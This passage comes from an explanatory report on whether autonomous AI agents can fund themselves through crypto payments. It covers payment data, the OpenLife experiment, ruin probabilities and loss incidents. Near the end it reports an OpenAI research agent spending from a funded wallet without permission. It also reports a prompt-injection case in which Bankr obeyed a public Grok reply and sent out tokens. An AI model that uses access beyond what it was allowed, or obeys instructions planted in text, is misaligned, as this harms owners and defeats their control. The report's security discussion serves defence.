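AI agents made only a small part of the remaining payments. Scripts and agents leave the same payment record, so Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either a listing in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. The agents' share was 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the looser test and 0.6% (about $154,000) under the stricter one. Both tests could miss an agent that keeps buying the same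 thing at the same price.

Hodge also estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Even if all of that went to other agents, it would cover the running costs of only about 120 to 260 Luna agents, or 11 to 24 Fable agents. Agents can earn more by selling to people and ordinary programs, but the estimate suggests that the market for agents selling to one another is still tiny.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. They found that 54% of that value moved between a wallet and itself or around a closed group of wallets. Another 17% stayed within groups of linked wallets, which might have been used to fake sales or might belong to a company that manages wallets for its customers.

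| Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hodge, all x402 payments | $52.7m |
| Hodge, after removing likely non-commerce | $25.6m |
| Visa, adjusted | $15.0m |
| Hodge, payments that look like an agent's | $0.15m to $1.9m |
| Ling and colleagues, all payments on Base | $44.1m |
| Ling and colleagues, Base payments not shown to be fictitious | $20.3m |
| Ling and colleagues, outside payments to a service they could name | $0.19m |

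The last figure is a minimum, because some of the other recipients may be genuine businesses that don't appear in the public catalogue.

A builder's sales count means little without evidence of who the buyers were, because circular payments can inflate it. In one case, 337 linked wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the wallet's original funder. A dashboard that treated receipts as revenue would have counted the full amount. Faking sales costs little because the x402 facilitator usually pays the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $356,000 in gas, or a quarter of a cent each.

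### What a typical service earns

In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services had 25,163 listings on Base, but they led to only 811 distinct payment addresses. Ling and colleagues found that 624 of these addresses had ever received a payment, and that their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Ninety-seven had earned at least $100, which is about what it costs to run the Luna agent for ten weeks.

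*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers a more recent 30-day period on Base, ending in early August 2026. It reports $639,049 in payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, an average of $7.58 per seller. That would pay for about a week of the $30-a-month server in the earlier examples. The true average could well be lower, because the count doesn't exclude circular payments.

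The average is even lower in AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money*, which counted 96,056 services with measured use on 2 December 2026. Their calls over 30 days were worth $74,931 at list price, or about $0.78 per service.

Even that average of 78 cents overstates what the typical service earned. The top three services accounted for $36,668, $12,720 and $7,136, about 75% of the total. The other 96,053 averaged 19 cents. Someone deciding whether to build a new service should expect closer to 19 cents than 78, though a few services can earn much more.

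These figures are also estimates. The index multiplies the number of calls reported by the providers' own systems by the price each provider advertises. A free trial, a failed payment or a call from the provider's own test program could therefore add to the total without bringing in any money. Between 2 and 5 December the total rose by 17% to $87,487, although AgentMarketIndex observed about a quarter fewer payments in the latest week than in the week before. The site has no payment receipts for any individual service, according to *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*. Many of the sellers may not be AI agents. The fourth-highest entry, for example, is a shop for a computer game.

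The Luna agent would need to sell about 1,280 calls a month at the average list price of 3.3 cents to cover its monthly costs of $42.50, but the average service on the index received 33 calls. The $42.50 excludes what the agent would pay for the model to answer those calls.

### Six agents looking for work

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by researchers in Japan, tested whether agents could find paid work outside DeFi. Its six agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They chose their own activities, and each model call reduced their budget. People created accounts for the agents and repaired faults, but did not direct their daily work.

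The first agent, called sami, started on 27 March 2026. *$600 to Live* (2026), a post in the agent's voice, describes a budget of $600 for thirty days, followed by shutdown. By the fourth day, the agent had submitted code for bounties, bid on jobs that each had 16 to 29 competing bids, and published 17 articles. It had earned nothing and spent about $60, according to *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026).

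None of the six agents earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out, so on 9 May the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents, which were better at solving problems that people gave them than at finding work that would support them, and their environment, where websites often required phone verification or blocked automated accounts.

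After 79 days, the agent sami had earned $50 and spent about $2,370, according to its blog (samiopenlife, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*). The $50 came from one job, building a bot for a client. Two publishing sites had closed the agent's accounts, and a job market had rejected all its bids.

The $2,370 is hard to reconcile with the paper. At the $12 to $15 a day that the agent first reported, $600 would last 40 to 50 days, which is consistent with the allowance starting 43 days after launch. Another 36 days at $15 would add $540, for a total of $1,140 by day 79. The blog instead gives a budget of $30 a day, which comes to exactly $2,370 over 79 days. The same total had already appeared on day 75 in the blog post *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, so it looks like a budget estimate rather than a record of actual spending. Revenue covered 2% of the higher figure and 4% of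 the lower one, so the researchers paid almost all of the costs either way.

The sources also differ on income. Masumori and colleagues describe a $5 book sale on day 85 as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. They may have excluded the $50 because someone on the project helped arrange the job, but neither source explains the difference. Counting both payments, sami had earned only $55 in 85 days.

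A more impressive version of the story circulated in August. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reported that the researchers had given six agents $600 each and left them alone, and that five had stopped running while sami supported itself through freelance work. The article relies on a single thread on X and advises readers to treat the details carefully. It conflicts with the paper, in which the researchers stayed involved and kept the agents running with an allowance. Some of the agents may have stopped after mid-June, when the paper's account ends, but no first-hand source seems to confirm which. If sami was still running in August, the most likely reason is that the researchers were still paying.

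## Reserves, losses and running out of money

An agent that covers its costs on average can still run out of money, because it has bills every day but its income is uneven. It stops when its wallet is empty, even if the following week would have been profitable. A reserve can cover its bills during an unprofitable period, but one mistake can lose the whole reserve.

### How long a balance lasts

Without income, an agent's runway is its balance divided by its daily cost. AURA's wake cycles cost $0.576 a day, so $50 would pay for about 87 days of them. Adding a $30-a-month server cuts that to 32 days. The same $50 would run the GPT-6 Luna agent from the earlier examples for 36 days and the Claude Fable agent for three.

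An agent that pays its bills in several currencies has a separate runway for each, and the shortest matters most. Suppose a Basileus agent holds $40 in USDC for model calls, $9 in ALEPH for its server and $1 in ether for gas. If the server costs $1 a day, the agent goes offline after nine days with most of its money unspent, unless it swaps some USDC for ALEPH in time.

### The chance of ever reaching zero

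Suppose an agent starts with W dollars and gains an average of μ dollars a day after all its costs, and its daily results have a standard deviation of σ dollars. If μ is positive, the chance that the balance ever reaches zero is approximately:

P(ruin) = exp(−2μW / σ²)

If μ is zero or negative, ruin is certain. The formula comes from insurance mathematics and appears in *Parisian Ruin of the Brownian Motion Risk Model* (2016). Maher, in *A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments*, calls it a "back of the envelope" calculation.

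An agent that makes an average of $2 a day and costs $1 a day to run has an average daily profit of μ = $1. If the standard deviation of its daily profit is $40, its results vary about as much from day to day as the value of $1,300 worth of ether.

With $1,000: exp(−2 × 1 × 1,000 / 1,600) = exp(−1.25) = **29%**

With $500: exp(−2 × 1 × 500 / 1,600) = exp(−0.625) = **54%**

To lose $1,000, the agent has to lose $500 and then another $500. Each loss has a 54% chance, and 54% of 54% is 29%. Every extra $500 in reserve therefore cuts the risk of running out of money by almost half, and the agent needs about $2,400 to bring that risk down to 5%.

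These are the chances of running out at any time in the future. The chance of running out in the first year is about 10% with $1,000 and 36% with $500. An agent that only breaks even is certain to run out eventually, but with $1,000 it has an 81% chance of surviving the first year, so surviving a year is weak evidence that an agent has a surplus.

The example is also generous, since $2 a day on $1,000 is a return of 73% a year before running costs. The formula assumes that the average and the spread never change, that each day's result is independent of the last, and that no day brings a very large loss. It also assumes that the agent doesn't reduce the size of its trades when its balance falls, and that its reserve holds its value.

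The last assumption fails if the agent keeps its reserve in ether. Maher proves that when a business invests its whole balance in a volatile asset and can suffer losses of any size, ruin is certain if the asset's average yearly return is less than half its variance. If ether's returns have a standard deviation of 60% a year, the variance is 0.36, so ether would have to return more than 18% a year on average to avoid certain ruin. This holds even if the agent has a steady operating surplus, which is a good reason to keep the money for bills in a stablecoin.

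An agent that sells services has a different pattern of income, with steady costs and occasional payments. Fahim and Zhu (2015), in *Optimal Investment in a Dual Risk Model*, study companies with this pattern. If average income exceeds cost, the chance of ruin again falls exponentially as starting capital grows. When payments vary in size, with many small ones and a few large ones (an exponential distribution), their equation gives:

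P(ruin) = exp(−W × (λ/ρ − 1/m))

Here λ is the average number of payments per day, ρ is the daily cost and m is the average payment. Suppose the Luna agent costs $1.40 a day and finds one job every 30 days, for $50 on average. Its income is 19% higher than its costs, but if it starts with $50, it has an 83% chance of running out of money. If it starts with $500, the chance is 15%. If the same income came from about 50 independent three-cent sales a day, the agent would be extremely unlikely to run out, even starting with $50.

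### Large single losses

Crypto prices sometimes fall much further in a day than the first formula allows for. Molly White describes a crash in which the median token fell by around 54% within minutes, while the amount that traders could buy or sell near the current price fell by more than 80% on major exchanges. On a $1,000 position, a 54% fall would lose $540, or 13.5 times the example agent's daily standard deviation. If daily results followed a normal distribution, a loss that large would essentially never happen. It would raise the agent's chance of eventual ruin from 29% to 56%.

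When very large losses are common enough for their distribution to be called heavy-tailed, the exponential formula no longer applies, according to *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026). The risk of ruin still falls as reserves grow, but much more slowly. Ruin then typically comes from one large shock rather than a build-up of small ones, according to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011).

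Reserves don't protect an agent from a mistake that empties its wallet. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of sending away everything it owns, it has a 31% chance of doing so within a year, whether it holds $1,000 or $100,000. With $1,000, the expected loss is $1 a day, which cancels the example agent's surplus.

### Lobstar Wilde

The best-known mistake of this kind happened in February 2026, after Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL. Pash described it in detail in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash.

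Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, along with the fees from trading. The agent developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people on X who begged for money. The transfer then went wrong as follows:

1. The agent produced a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider rejected every later request that included it, and the agent stalled for more than six hours.
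2. The software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.
3. Pash started a new session. The agent's files survived, but none of them mentioned the 52 million tokens.
4. The agent read its old logs and resumed giving money away. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus.
5. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It took all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

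Pash puts the intended gift at about three times the $100 that Marino and Juels report. His account also shows that the agent understood the request but misread its own balance. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, wrongly attributes the loss to a misunderstanding of the request. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have prevented the loss, as would a few lines of code blocking any gift above $500.

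Reports disagree on the size of the loss. Pash values the tokens at roughly $450,000, SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at about $441,000, and ForkLog at about $250,000. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) may explain the difference. It reports that the tokens were worth $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later.

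The recipient reportedly sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of the $441,000 figure. SolanaFloor suggests he got so little because there were too few buyers. If he sold them all at once in one constant-product pool, the pool would have held only about $44,000 to $48,000 of the other asset. The agent might have got more by selling slowly, but $40,000 is a better estimate than $441,000 of what it could have raised quickly to pay a bill.

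According to Pash, publicity from the mistake increased trading in the token, and the agent's wallet soon held over $300,000. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading within 24 hours, so a 0.6% fee on those trades would be enough to explain the increase in the balance. Pash doesn't say how much of the balance was in tokens that would be hard to sell, or what the agent cost to run. An agent without a large audience would have lost the tokens without gaining this income.

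### Other losses that small margins can't absorb

A software fault led Lobstar Wilde to make an irreversible payment by mistake. In their survey of security in agent commerce, Mao and colleagues also find that a problem in one part of a system often causes a loss in another. They think the most immediate risks come from public text, outside tools and software components that can lead directly to an authorised transaction.

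An agent's language model reads instructions and data in the same form, so the agent can mistake malicious text in a news article, a token's description or another agent's message for an instruction from its owner. If the agent saves that text in memory, it can make the same mistake in later sessions.

In May 2026, the trading service Bankr treated a public reply from xAI's Grok as an instruction and sent about $200,000 in tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. A developer said 80% of the money had come back. Bankr had previously blocked such replies, but its developers did not carry the protection over to the latest version.

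Later that month, an attacker gained access to 14 Bankr wallets, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. Bankr promised to repay them and suspended all swaps and transfers while it investigated. Such a suspension can also stop an agent that has lost nothing, if a bill comes due while it can't move its money.

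A badly wrong price feed can cause one disastrous trade. A small, persistent error is harder to notice because each trade still looks reasonable. If a manipulated feed makes an agent overpay by 0.5% on a $350 trade each day, it loses $1.75 a day, which is more than the example agent's surplus. Mao and colleagues recommend comparing sources and watching for gradual changes over days or weeks.

**Failed and stuck transactions.** An agent can limit how far the price may move before its trade goes through. This protects it from traders who exploit its pending order. But if the limit is too tight, many trades fail when prices are moving quickly, and the agent may still owe gas for them. A transaction with too low a fee can wait and hold up later ones from the same address. If the agent assumes a waiting payment has failed and makes a new one, it may pay twice.

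An agent that runs out of money for gas may also take it from another wallet. Grigera Naón (2026) reported such a case in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. In June 2026, an OpenAI research agent had to update a crypto trading app and test it on one of Ethereum's test networks. After failing to get free tokens for the fees, it spent some from a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but an owner should still keep the keys to other wallets where an agent can't access them.

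**Lending pools.** Depositors can lose money if an attacker exploits the protocol or borrowers' collateral falls too far in value. In April 2026 alone, Bitcoinist reports, attackers took $280 million from Drift Protocol and $292 million from Kelp. At 4% interest, a 4% loss wipes out a year's income. Even a sound pool can make depositors wait to withdraw their money. To cover such a delay, AURA could keep a month of running costs, about $47 with a server, outside the pool, and would lose less than $2 a year in interest.

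**Stablecoins.** USDC briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023, after Circle disclosed that part of its reserves was in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. An agent that sold a $5,260 balance at 88 cents would have lost $631, equal to three years of interest on that balance at 4%. The price recovered fully within days, so a rule meant to prevent losses by selling whenever the price drops can instead cause them.

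### Hoarding and recklessness

According to the project's Devfolio entry, early Basileus agents either hoarded their money or traded recklessly. After many versions, their builder settled on three adjustable limits: a minimum balance for survival, a target for idle money and a maximum size for each trade. The entry doesn't give their values.

The ruin formula shows why very small and very large trades are both dangerous. In this table, the earlier agent still has $1,000 and a running cost of $1 a day, and only the size of its trades changes.

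| Trade size | Average trading gain per day | Surplus per day | Standard deviation | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $1.00 | $0 | $20 | Certain |
| Three quarters | $1.50 | $0.50 | $30 | 33% |
| Original | $2.00 | $1.00 | $40 | 29% |
| Double | $4.00 | $3.00 | $80 | 39% |
| Four times | $8.00 | $7.00 | $160 | 58% |

If its trades are small, the agent can't earn enough to cover its running costs, but larger trades make it more likely that a run of losses will empty the wallet. Under these assumptions, the risk of running out of money is lowest when the average trading gain is twice the running cost. An owner who can afford to lose the $1,000 might still prefer the largest trades, because they bring in seven times the surplus on average.

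All of this assumes that the agent's trades make money on average, but most agents in the public tests did not achieve that. An agent that loses money by trading is better off hoarding it. With $1,000 and running costs of $1 a day, it would last 1,000 days without trading, and longer if it lent the money out.

### What protection costs

A larger reserve is fairly cheap. The example agent needs an extra $1,400 to cut its risk of ruin to 5%. Leaving that money idle instead of earning 4% on it costs $56 a year, about 15% of the agent's expected surplus. Lending it out avoids that cost but brings back the risk of a pool failure. The owner also has to supply the money at the start, because an agent whose wallet is topped up after a bad month is no longer self-funding.

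Spending caps have little downside in normal use, but they can block a large trade that would have been worthwhile. In the table, an agent whose cap halved every trade would be certain to run out of money. A cap on gifts or payments to new addresses avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict trading. Mao and colleagues note that a smart contract can enforce limits that are hard to tamper with, though changing them takes time and gas.

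According to Mao and colleagues, the strongest single defence is to check each transaction against fixed rules before the agent signs it. These checks add delay, but ordinary code can run them without any model calls. Having a second model repeat every decision could double the inference bill, and may not help if both models make the same mistake. Filtering suspicious text is cheaper, but might remove a genuine headline about a market crash.

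Human approval can catch mistakes that fixed rules miss, but people's time is expensive. At $50 an hour, one minute a day costs $304 a year, most of the example agent's expected surplus of $365. The break-even condition leaves out the owner's labour, so the agent could still appear to fund itself. Approving only unusual transactions, perhaps one a month at a minute each, would cost about $10 a year. Waiting for approval matters little for a monthly change to a portfolio, but a price gap that lasts a few seconds will close before the owner can respond.
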